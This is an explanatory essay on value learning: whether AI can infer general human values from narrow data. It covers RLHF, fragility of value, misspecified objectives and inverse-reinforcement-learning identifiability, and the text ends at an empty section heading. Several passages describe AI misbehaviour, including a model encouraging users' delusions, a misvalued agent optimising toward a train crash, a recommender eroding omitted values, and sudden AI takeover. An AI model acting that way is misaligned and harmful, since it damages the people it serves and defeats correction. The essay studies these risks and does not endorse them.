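# Can a machine learn general human values from a narrow record of experience?

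## What would it mean to learn general values from a narrow record?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to learn what people care about from data instead of from handwritten rules. The data usually capture much less experience than a human life contains. People form their values over years of seeing and touching things, getting hurt, dealing with relatives and strangers, and living with the results of their actions. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word, starts from writing.

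Suppose such a model runs a woman's household while she is at sea and can't be reached. Her closest friend is going into hospital and asks to leave a tank with his four scorpions in her spare room for a month. The lid does not quite close. The model's training text contains a great deal about pain, scorpions and friendship, but the model has never been stung or had a friend, and nobody has written down what this woman thinks about this tank. It still has to judge how she would weigh disappointing her friend against the risk that a scorpion escapes and stings someone. It may misjudge what she would want, or it may judge correctly and then act on something else. These are separate failures and need separate evidence.

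### Values and records

A value is something an agent cares about, and it shows in how the agent ranks and chooses among outcomes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) represents a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. By this definition, the woman on the ship already has a value about scorpions in her spare room, even if she has never considered the possibility.

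A general value system is a set of values that an agent can use to reach sound verdicts in situations unlike those it learned them from, which researchers call out of distribution. What counts as sound is open to dispute. De Font-Reaulx mentions a smoker who values smoking only because he believes it harmless, and asks whether a machine should serve what he wants or what he would want if he knew better. For most purposes, a weak standard is enough, under which a verdict is unsound if the people concerned would reject the outcome once they saw it.

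The sensory record is all the data a learner has received, whether text, images, sound, touch or the results of its own actions. Its breadth is how varied that data is, and there are four kinds of variety.

- **Senses.** A child who has seen a nettle and also brushed against one has two sources of information about the same plant.
- **Situations.** A nurse who has worked in a casualty ward, a school and a prison has seen what people want under more conditions than a nurse who has only known the ward.
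- **People.** Someone who grows up in a port hears from more people with conflicting wishes than someone on a remote farm.
- **Consequences of one's own acts.** A boy lies to his sister, and she believes nothing he tells her for a week. A boy who watches this happen to somebody else learns some of the same facts, but he pays nothing for them. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) sets out a view on which experience just is the history of one's own interactions with the world.

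A record can be wide in one of these and narrow in another:

| Record | Senses | Situations | People | Consequences of own acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text from the web | None, only descriptions | Very wide, where people write about them | Very wide | None |
| One fixed camera in a kitchen | Sight | Narrow | One household | None |
| A few thousand human judgements of a model's answers | None | As wide as the questions | A small group of raters | Thin: each answer earns a verdict |
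| A child's first ten years | All | Moderate | Dozens, known closely | Constant |

An earlier scheme, in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), orders a language learner's data into five "World Scopes", from a fixed body of text through the internet, perception and embodiment (having a body through which one senses, acts and can come to harm) to social life. The paper is about grounding, the connection between words and the things or experiences they stand for. This order fits values poorly because it suggests that each scope includes the ones before it. The ten-year-old has touch and consequences, but has heard from far fewer people than have written for the web. Width in one column may make up for a gap in another, so that enough written accounts of pain could substitute for feeling it. Finding out whether they can requires evidence, because the definitions do not settle it.

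### How developers train a language model

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each guess a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. Nobody marks the text as good or bad, so the model also gets practice at continuing any ransom notes in the text. Post-training is whatever developers do afterwards to shape how the model behaves. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer and gives higher scores to those that people would probably pick. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The reward model can score millions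 of answers that no person will read.

The same sort of feedback has taught robots to do backflips: people watched short clips of the attempts and chose the best-looking one. The 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* doubts that this method will work for kindness or truthfulness, since people want an assistant to be truthful but also to keep a confidence or spare someone an insult. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as giving a system a partial encoding of human values.

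### Representing a value and holding one

An agent represents a value if it can predict or describe what someone values, and it holds a value if that value motivates it to act, even when nobody asks about it. For example, a con artist has to represent his victim's values fairly well but does not hold them.

Pretraining makes this distinction especially important for language models. A model needs to represent what hurts people to continue a story about a gentle nurse, and it needs the same information to continue one about a torturer. We should therefore expect a high score on a test of moral knowledge whether a system holds the values in question, opposite values or none, so the score does not favour any of these possibilities. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the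 example of ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly but has encouraged such people in their delusions.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguishes *specifying* human values, in a form that others can read and use, from both understanding them and caring about them. He argues that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year, can tell people on request which outcomes are good or bad about as reliably as an average person. That would go a long way towards specifying human values. Barnett says he is not claiming that GPT-4 cares about them.

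Having a concept of a value may still affect whether a model later comes to hold it. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that pretraining on human writing gives a model concepts such as honesty early on, and thinks this makes them more likely to shape its motives. Natural selection could not use a concept of genetic fitness in this way, because early humans had none. This is a reason to think that training *could* produce a model that holds honesty as a value, but we have to look at what the model does to find out whether it has.

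Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested whether the values that language models and people declare match the actions they choose. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions for each, with every action serving one of ten basic values such as security, benevolence or power. Ten models and 47 people chose among the actions and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The correlation between questionnaire and choices (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none) was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. In a separate task, the researchers named a value and asked four of the models which action served it, and the models were right 88.7% of the time. So the models could usually recognise which action served a value, but the values they declared were a poor guide to the actions they chose.

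People hold values and show nearly the same gap, so the 0.32 does not measure how far models hold values. The size of the gap also depends on the method. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that declared values match forced choices much better if models may answer "neutral" when declaring them, but that for many models the match falls to about zero or below if they may also stay neutral when choosing. Ticking an option under a stranger's story is a weak kind of action, because the model gives up nothing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) takes its terms for the two measurements, stated and revealed preferences, from economics, where revealed preferences come from choices people make in real settings with real trade-offs.

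### The value generalisation problem

Even a machine that held every value it had learned would face the trouble with the tank, which De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. Let V be all of a person's values, and let S be the small subset she can communicate through her actions. The machine forms an estimate, V′, from S. Even if V′ agrees with V everywhere on S, that doesn't settle what V′ assigns to outcomes outside S. For example, De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it, say by running away from one.

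Statistics can help with some cases the record doesn't cover. Spotify predicts fairly well whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band, because it has data on so many other listeners. The method works less well when a judgement depends on someone's personal circumstances, and it has no data to generalise from when an outcome has never occurred.

How much this matters depends on R, the set of outcomes the machine can bring about. If the machine only picks the next song, R is small and most of the outcomes in it have precedents. If it runs laboratories or a power grid, R includes outcomes that nobody has lived through. More capability enlarges R but not S, so there are more outcomes that the machine can bring about without having learned anybody's attitude toward them. These added outcomes also have the fewest precedents.

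Power brings a further difficulty. An agent that searches R for the outcome with the highest score will tend to find the places where its scores are too high. Cross and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. In their simplest model the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and both the humans and the agent give each state a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees only that the two valuations differ on at most a fraction β of the states. The agent's valuation is *catastrophic* if pursuing it with ever greater power always ends in the state that humans value least. If humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic valuation can pass the training test exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|, which means as soon as the test tolerates a single wrong state. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

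| State of the junction | Human value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states and will still cause the crash. If it had learned from the line's ordinary operation, the crash would also be the one state missing from its record, because railway staff work to prevent it. With twenty switches there are over a million states, and a single error among them is enough to cause a crash.

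The theorem shows that a bad valuation can get through, but not how often training would produce one. It also assumes that optimisation continues indefinitely. There is more room for error when people are easier to please. If they regard k states as perfect and assign at least three different values overall, the threshold rises to (k + 1)/|X|.

### Complexity and missing pieces

If people valued things strictly in proportion to pleasure and pain, S would do. A modest number of observations would reveal the rule, and the rule would cover the rest. De Font-Reaulx lists some things that people in fact value, among them fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and no common measure is obvious. (He thinks the disorder is only apparent, because a machine could infer many values from more basic ones.)

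The best-known statement of the opposing view comes from Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* he imagines a device that makes any specified outcome happen. Its owner wants his mother out of a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window instead. He wants her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and would prefer not to lose the family dog. Yudkowsky holds that such a list does not reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness. In a note of May 2024 he adds that the argument was always about how much has to go into what the machine *wants*, and never about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. The argument therefore concerns whether a machine would hold human values.

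The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* distinguishes two claims. Complexity means that no short set of rules sums up what people care about. Fragility means that losing even a small part of those rules could lead to results most people would find unacceptable, just as dialing nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the friend being called. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues for the second claim with examples. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might pursue feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they match reality, and so feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. Yudkowsky claims that some omissions would be fatal on their own, but not that every omission would be.

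Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how optimizing an incomplete objective can cause harm. People care about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited. The machine scores higher by moving resources away from the omitted attributes, and if it settles anywhere, it settles where those attributes are at their minimum. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four may sum to at most 100. Suppose, for illustration, that the four start at 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, and that none can fall below zero. Their total value is then about 17.6. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the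 total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, with the first two at 7.1 and the others at zero. Someone who watched only the early stage would think the objective was a good one. The floor of zero limits the loss in this case, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large when the floor is low enough and no gain in the included attributes can make up for an ever deeper loss in an omitted one.

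People who accept that human values are complex draw different conclusions. Carlsmith agrees that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave little of value, but replies that nobody needs to build such an optimiser, because a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can be wrong about much else without that result. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubts the examples of fragility, in which a person writes down human values and forgets one. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that learned from pictures of faces would also be imperfect, but its faces would mostly look like faces. She also expects people to be able to correct the errors, provided that AI does not take over suddenly.

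The comparison with faces is good, and it also shows how a narrow record limits what a system can learn. Nostrils appear in nearly every photograph of a face, so the system learns them without anyone having to remember to specify them. A system trained only on front-on portraits will get the nostrils right but will have no information about the back of the head, and another million such portraits will not provide any.

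## Can a limited record of behaviour determine a person's values at all?

Even an unlimited record of behaviour can leave a person's values undetermined, and mathematicians can state this limit exactly. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores how good each action is in each situation, and a machine searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Whether it can succeed depends on identifiability, which means that enough data would leave only one possible answer.

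A machine can copy someone's behaviour without knowing their reward function, but it needs the reward function when circumstances change. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. Economists who know only how investors trade today can't predict how those investors would trade under the tax, because that depends on what the investors want from trading.

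### One environment, many rewards

Suppose a machine has watched a man for so long that it knows exactly how often he does each thing in each situation, and what each act leads to. He favours better acts but doesn't always take the best one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every reward function that could explain his behaviour has the form

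r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the state he is in, a is an act open to him there, and s' is a state he may end up in next.
- r(s,a) is the reward he gets for doing a in s.
- π(a|s) is how often he picks a when he is in s.
- λ sets how far he spreads his choices. Near zero he almost always takes the best act, and when λ is large he picks nearly at random.
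- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the weight he gives to the next step compared with this one.
- T(s'|s,a) is the probability that doing a in s leads to s', and Σ adds up over all the possible s'.
- v(s) is the total he can expect from s onwards, with later reward discounted by γ. In this model the total includes a small bonus for keeping his choices varied.

The machine has every term on the right-hand side except v, and nothing in the man's behaviour fixes v. Let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') be how good an act looks to him, counting both what it brings now and what it leads to. Substituting the formula for r cancels the two sums and leaves Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). He picks each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), which equals π(a|s) times exp(v(s)/λ). The second factor is the same for every act open to him in s, so it doesn't affect his choice,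 and he behaves exactly as observed. An analyst can therefore choose any numbers for v and get a reward function that fits his behaviour perfectly. Cao and colleagues also prove that these numbers are then the totals the man would expect.

A small example illustrates this freedom. A man can be at home or at work, and in either place he can stay or switch. He picks each act half the time wherever he is. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The natural logarithm of one half is −0.693. If v = (0, 0), he expects as much from home as from work, and every reward is −0.693. The bonus for variety adds 0.693 a step, so the totals come to zero. If v = (1, 0), home is worth 1 more to him than work, and the reward for staying at home is −0.693 − 0.5 × 1 + 1 = −0.193. The other rewards are calculated in the same way.

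| | Indifferent man, v = (0, 0) | Home-loving man, v = (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward at home for staying | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| Reward at home for switching | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Reward at work for staying | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Reward at work for switching | −0.693 | −1.193 |
| How often he leaves home, γ = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| How often he leaves home, γ = 0.9 | 50% | about 40% |

The home-loving man does better at home than at work whatever he does there, but he enjoys the trip to work and dislikes the trip back. Going to work is immediately worth 0.5 more to him than staying at home, and going home is worth 0.5 less than staying at work. Being at home at the next step is worth 1 more than being at work, which he discounts by half to 0.5. The two amounts cancel out, so he might as well toss a coin to decide whether to travel, just like the man who doesn't care where he is.

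Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With |S| states and |A| acts, there are |S| × |A| unknown rewards. The observed frequencies provide only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the frequencies in each state add up to 1. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, or two in the example. One is a constant added to every reward, which never changes what anybody does, and the other is how much more the man values home than work.

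Practical algorithms still return a single reward function by adding an assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that many of them in effect treat v as constant, as if the person ignored the future. Such an algorithm would return the result that the man is indifferent, whichever of the two he was. A man who always took the best act would reveal even less, because the machine would learn only which act was best in each state, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit anything he did.

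### Watching the same person in a second environment

If γ rises to 0.9, the future counts for more. γ can be read as the chance that the present arrangement lasts another day, so this might be the week the man's employer extends his temporary contract. The indifferent man still leaves home half the time. The home-loving man still gains 0.5 more from the trip to work than from staying, but he now loses 0.9 by giving up home. He leaves with probability 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40%.

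The new frequency is enough to tell apart all the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour. If d is how much more home is worth to him than work, the chance that he leaves home is now 1/(1 + e^(0.4d)). If he leaves 50% of the time, d is 0, and if he leaves 31% of the time, d is 2. Watching him for another ten years at γ = 0.5 would have confirmed the coin toss but would not have helped determine d.

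Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Take two environments that differ in γ, in T or in both, and in which the person has the same reward function. They identify the reward function up to a constant if the pair is *value-distinguishing*, meaning roughly that a wrong guess about v in one environment cannot be hidden by a wrong guess about v in the other. This is hard to check directly. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test, and proved that identification is impossible without it:

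rank [ I − γ₁T₁(a)  I − γ₂T₂(a) ], stacked over all acts a, = 2|S| − 1

Here T₁(a) is a table of the probabilities for act a in the first environment, with a row for each starting state and a column for each state that may follow. T₂(a) is the corresponding table for the second environment, and I is a table of the same size with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rank of a table is the number of rows that give independent information. The two environments have 2|S| unknown values of v between them, and each row of the stacked table is an equation that constrains those values. The condition requires enough independent equations to determine these values up to the one harmless constant. For home and work, with γ at 0.5 and 0.9, the stacked table has four rows and the required rank of 3.

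In small artificial worlds, two environments need not be very different for behaviour in them to determine a person's values. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 acts, and in all 100 runs the rank was 35, exactly the number needed. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often a step went astray was enough, and so was changing γ alone. These results assume that the person follows the choice rule exactly and that the analyst knows what every act leads to, so they are best read as an upper limit on what an observer of real people could learn.

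### Things that no act can affect

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of people in any number of environments will not identify the reward function if there is an exogenous variable, a part of the situation that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Suppose the man gets 5 extra units of reward whenever the sun shines. He gets them whether he stays or switches, so they never affect his choices. If he goes outdoors on sunny days, we learn that he prefers being out to being in when it is sunny, but not whether he is glad that it is sunny.

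Much of what people care about is exogenous, meaning that their actions don't affect it. For most of us, this includes the survival of the tiger and the outcome of a war in another country.

Failing to identify the reward often does no harm. Rolland and colleagues also show that an observer can predict the best behaviour in a third environment without knowing the reward, exactly when watching someone there would not narrow down the reward any further. In a simulated grid where wind pushed walkers about, watching four walkers, each under a different pattern of winds, did not reveal the reward function but was enough to compute the best route under any other pattern. The proof assumes that nobody can control the wind. If a machine could switch it off, De Font-Reaulx's value generalisation problem would return, because the machine would need to know how much people like wind, and the four walkers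 provide no information about that.

When data alone cannot determine the reward, assumptions can fill the gap. In a 400-state model of a firm that invests under unpredictable productivity shocks, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward depended on three known quantities (its sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the reward exactly.

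### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can choose an agent's environments learns much more about its values than one who cannot. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that always take the best action. They first set aside representational unidentifiability, which is ambiguity only about units. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, is like switching from dollars to cents, so no experiment can remove this ambiguity or needs to. In experimental unidentifiability, by contrast, the rewards that fit the observations imply different preferences.

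In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may want only x, or it may also like square y, though less, and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls reveals that y does attract it. In another layout, the agent settles for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which begins to show how much it likes y compared with x.

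If the experimenter can build any environment, a small number of experiments is enough. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent choose within each pair whether to stay or move to the other state. Each experiment halves the number of candidates. A similar procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent switches its choice gives that state's position on the scale from worst to best. One experiment can offer this choice in all the states at once and halve the remaining uncertainty about each of them. With d states and an accuracy of ε, the number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε). For a thousand states and an accuracy of one hundredth, fewer than 30 experiments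 are enough.

Nobody could do this to a person, because she would have to gamble on the worst situation of her life. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can change the environment at will. When only some environments are available, they suggest always picking the one that is guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this rule comes close to the best possible choice.

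Asking questions takes less work than building mazes. A machine could look for reward functions that fit the record equally well but differ on an unfamiliar case, and then ask the person about that case. But people's answers about unfamiliar cases are often contradictory, and how well those answers cover later cases is a separate problem.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

An observer needs to remove only the ambiguity that would change a later decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use this criterion to test sources of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each source, they work out which reward functions an observer could not tell apart even with infinite data. The source is good enough for a given purpose if reward functions that it leaves indistinguishable from one another would all lead to the same result.

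Most sources are adequate for finding the best behaviour in the *same* environment. At γ = 0.5, a machine that confuses the indifferent man with the home-loving one won't give either of them bad advice, because each does equally well whether he stays or switches.

Human comparisons between two stretches of behaviour are a more complicated case. If people never make mistakes, their choices show that A beats B and B beats C, but not by how much. That fails the test, because a machine's choice between B for certain and a gamble on A or C depends on the size of those differences. People who sometimes pick the worse option provide more information if they err more often, in a known way, the closer the two options are in value, because their error rate then shows how close the options are. With enough of these comparisons, including some of very short stretches, the machine can work out the reward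 of everything that can happen in the environment, but not of anything that cannot happen there.

The test gives a much worse result when the consequences of acts change. Consider a woman who takes a bus that is late one day in five. Being on time is worth 10 to her and being late is worth −10, so the average is 6. Her behaviour depends only on the average, so she would act the same way if both outcomes were worth 6, or if being on time were worth 5 and being late 10. Then the timetable changes and the bus is late half the time. Her average falls to 0, but the other two reward functions give averages of 6 and 7.5, so a machine that picked either of them will recommend that she keep taking the bus. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any act whose consequences have changed, and any average we choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the act that average in the new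 environment.

Rolland and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion because they define reward differently. In their model, reward depends only on the state and the action and stays the same when the environment changes, so the woman would get 6 from taking the bus no matter how often it was late. This is usually false for people, because they care how things turn out. An analyst can fix the model by treating "arrived late" as a separate state, but must know beforehand that lateness matters to the woman. Skalse and colleagues recommend collecting data from several environments, because most sources of data from a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguities about reward.

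### Telling values from mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how people get from wanting something to doing it. In the model of Cao and colleagues, the man's lapses are random, and λ measures how common they are. Real people also make systematic mistakes. They are overconfident, underestimate how long a job will take, and forget things.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing what mistakes a person makes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, which is everything that turns wants into acts, including biases and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). That is like seeing the number 12 and trying to work out whether someone multiplied 3 by 4, 2 by 6, or −3 by −4.

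Suppose the woman who has gone to sea turned down every lodger who ever asked for her spare room. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction allows at least these explanations:

| What she wants (R) | How she gets from wants to acts (p) |
| --- | --- |
| An empty room | She reasons fairly well |
| Nothing at all | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| To perform exactly the acts she performs | She always takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
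| To avoid exactly the acts she performs | She always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
| Anything but an empty room | She reasons just as in the first row, but pursues the opposite of what she wants |

All five explanations fit her behaviour, and watching her in more houses would not help, because each can account for whatever she does in any house. This ambiguity is worse than the one between the two men, which one new environment resolved. Armstrong and Mindermann show that *any* reward function fits the behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier theorem that a machine acting on its best guess cannot rule out losing at least half the maximum possible loss.

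Occam's razor, the usual scientific rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations in the middle of the table only add a line such as "and this is exactly what she wants" to that description, so they are among the simplest available. The explanations in the first and last rows differ by two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those either.

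The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which acts were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, people's offers for various goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's values would have to include how far off each offer was and why the effect was stronger for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible explanation is longer as a conjecture. They support it with studies in which judgements about what is rational differed between cultures, and in which people changed their own judgements after hearing an argument. Their proof that the absurd explanations are short is firmer, although it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

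The result also applies to what people say, since speaking is behaviour. If the woman wrote to a friend that she can't stand lodgers, her letter would fit both the first row and the last, in which she does and says the opposite of what would serve her. A reader can learn about her values from the letter only by assuming that people mostly say what they mean.

### What the learner assumes

People do make that assumption, along with many others, when they infer what someone else wants. If a man runs down a station platform, misses his train and swears, everyone there concludes that he wanted to catch it. Nobody considers the possibility that he wanted to miss it and chose his actions badly. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational that they did not get from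 observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. A machine may still be able to learn what people value from what they do, but the theorem shows that it has to start with something besides the data and a preference for simplicity.

Machine learning in general relies on assumptions that go beyond the data. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, favours smooth boundaries between categories. This helps networks recognise new pictures because the boundaries between categories of pictures are mostly smooth. For values, designers could supply the useful assumptions, or the machine could pick them up while learning something else.

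In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) gives a reason to think that a machine would learn a good deal from a limited record. His hypothesis is that everything about a physical system that matters far away from it can be captured in a summary much shorter than a full description of the system. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at them. A cubic metre of air contains about 10²⁵ molecules, but for most purposes an engineer needs only its temperature, pressure and volume, and a machine that had to predict the air's behaviour would probably find the same three quantities. If the hypothesis is right, a machine may form the concepts of a tree, a person and an injury without anyone defining them. That would rule out a vast number of reward functions defined in terms that no person would recognise.

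Wentworth calls such concepts the inputs to human values, and a machine can learn them without learning the values themselves. For example, it can have our concept of an injury and still not know whether a man who keeps injuring himself wants to. The hypothesis would answer Armstrong and Mindermann only if "wanting" and "making a mistake" were also natural concepts, ones that any good predictor of people would form. That is plausible, because people use both concepts to predict each other, but it is a larger claim than the one about trees. Even *Alignment By Default*, an essay sympathetic to the idea, gives only about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce an AI with the right values.

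A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* questions whether there is only one good set of concepts, since rival schools of scientists describe the same phenomena in different terms and more than one description can be useful. The commenter is still fairly optimistic, and expects a machine to have our concepts somewhere among its own, where we would then have to find them. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from one mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Theorems can support the mathematical account, but supporting the claim about what systems learn requires tests on actual learners.

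Another argument is that training for prediction leads away from human values. Values appear only at a level of description between biology and population statistics, and training that rewards only accurate predictions does nothing to keep a machine at that level. With enough data and computing power, the machine could predict a woman's next move better from the state of her nerve cells than from what she wants. Training would therefore push it towards modelling the cells, and it could end up with an excellent model of her in which no part corresponds to her values.

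A machine could express a person's values in terms of cells, but the level of description affects how those values extend to new cases. Suppose a man wants to stay healthy. At present, a machine that aimed to keep his organs in their usual condition would recommend much the same treatments as one that aimed at his health. If surgeons could replace his organs with better artificial ones, he might be delighted, but the machine that had learned about organs would try to prevent the operation. People face a similar problem in learning each other's values. Human brains also store concepts in their own individual ways, and a traveller who makes an honest effort can still learn what people in another country care about. But people who agree about every ordinary case can disagree sharply about an imagined utopia.

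The argument is strongest for a machine with almost unlimited resources. A machine that cannot track billions of cells has to summarise, and "she wants the room to herself" is a short summary that predicts a lot of what she will do.

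## How do people reach general values from a single life?

People can judge new cases even though they have seen only a small part of the world. De Font-Reaulx has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but he is highly confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He could not have learned this from anything the cousin did. People also form their own values about things they have only just heard of. Someone who learns that a firm sells chatbots that imitate dead relatives may find the idea comforting or horrible within seconds.

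Some researchers say that most values follow from other values, so a few basic ones cover many cases. Others say that children infer general principles from the choices of the people around them. Still others point to inborn rewards that steer what a child learns to want, or to a lifetime of experience and culture. These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because working out what people value is a different task from coming to hold a value.

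### Values that follow from other values

People value many things because of other things they value. De Font-Reaulx proposes this formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for itself, and the sum runs over all the other outcomes x that o makes more or less likely. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x:

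Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

P(x|o) is the probability of x if o happens, and ¬ means "not".

His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccination. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 2%. The first bracket is −100 × 0.02 = −2 and the second is −100 × 0.10 = −10, so the vaccination is worth +8. We can work this out without observing her attitude to vaccines. If the needle hurts a little, r(o) might be −1 and the total 7. If she is already immune to the flu, both risks are zero and the total is −1, from the pain alone.

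The probabilities are Miriam's own, so an observer has to know what she believes as well as what she wants. The probabilities also have to describe what the vaccination would *change*. If frail people get vaccinated more often, Miriam's vaccination is evidence that she is frail and more likely to catch the flu, but that gives her no reason to avoid the vaccine.

An observer can also infer a person's goal from their action. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, she probably wants to avoid the flu, and will probably keep away from a coughing colleague too. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can miss this because it may treat vaccination itself as what Miriam finds rewarding. Another colleague might get the same injection only because the employer gives a day off for it. They rank vaccination equally high, but if the flu died out, only the colleague would keep getting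 vaccinated. An observer who has recorded only the rankings cannot predict this difference.

The same calculation applies to the four scorpions in the spare room. Suppose the woman at sea values a damaged friendship at −20 and a sting at −200. If taking the tank lowers the chance of damaging the friendship from 40% to 5%, that is worth +7. If it raises the chance that somebody gets stung from zero to 2%, that is worth −4, so the total is +3 and the answer is yes. If the loose lid makes the chance of a sting 5%, that is worth −10, so the total is −3 and the answer is no.

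Those answers depend on the −20 and the −200, and a machine would have to get both numbers from somewhere. It could work them out partly from other values, since a sting is bad partly because it means pain and a trip to hospital, but it can't derive every value from another one. In a passage de Font-Reaulx quotes, the philosopher David Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health because sickness is painful, and he can give no further reason for hating pain. At that point only r(o) is left, and the formula takes r as given. De Font-Reaulx traces r to a basic capacity to find experiences good or bad, and adds that the obvious candidates, pleasure and pain, fit the evidence poorly.

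The formula therefore helps most where a new outcome matters because of its effects. An unprecedented catastrophe would wreck nearly everything people care about, so a machine could infer that they don't want it. The formula helps least with cases like the imitation of a dead relative, where people may agree about every effect and still disagree about the imitation itself. An error in r spreads to every value that depends on it. The method also assumes that people's values fit together roughly as the formula requires, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish this.

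### Inferring principles from other people's choices

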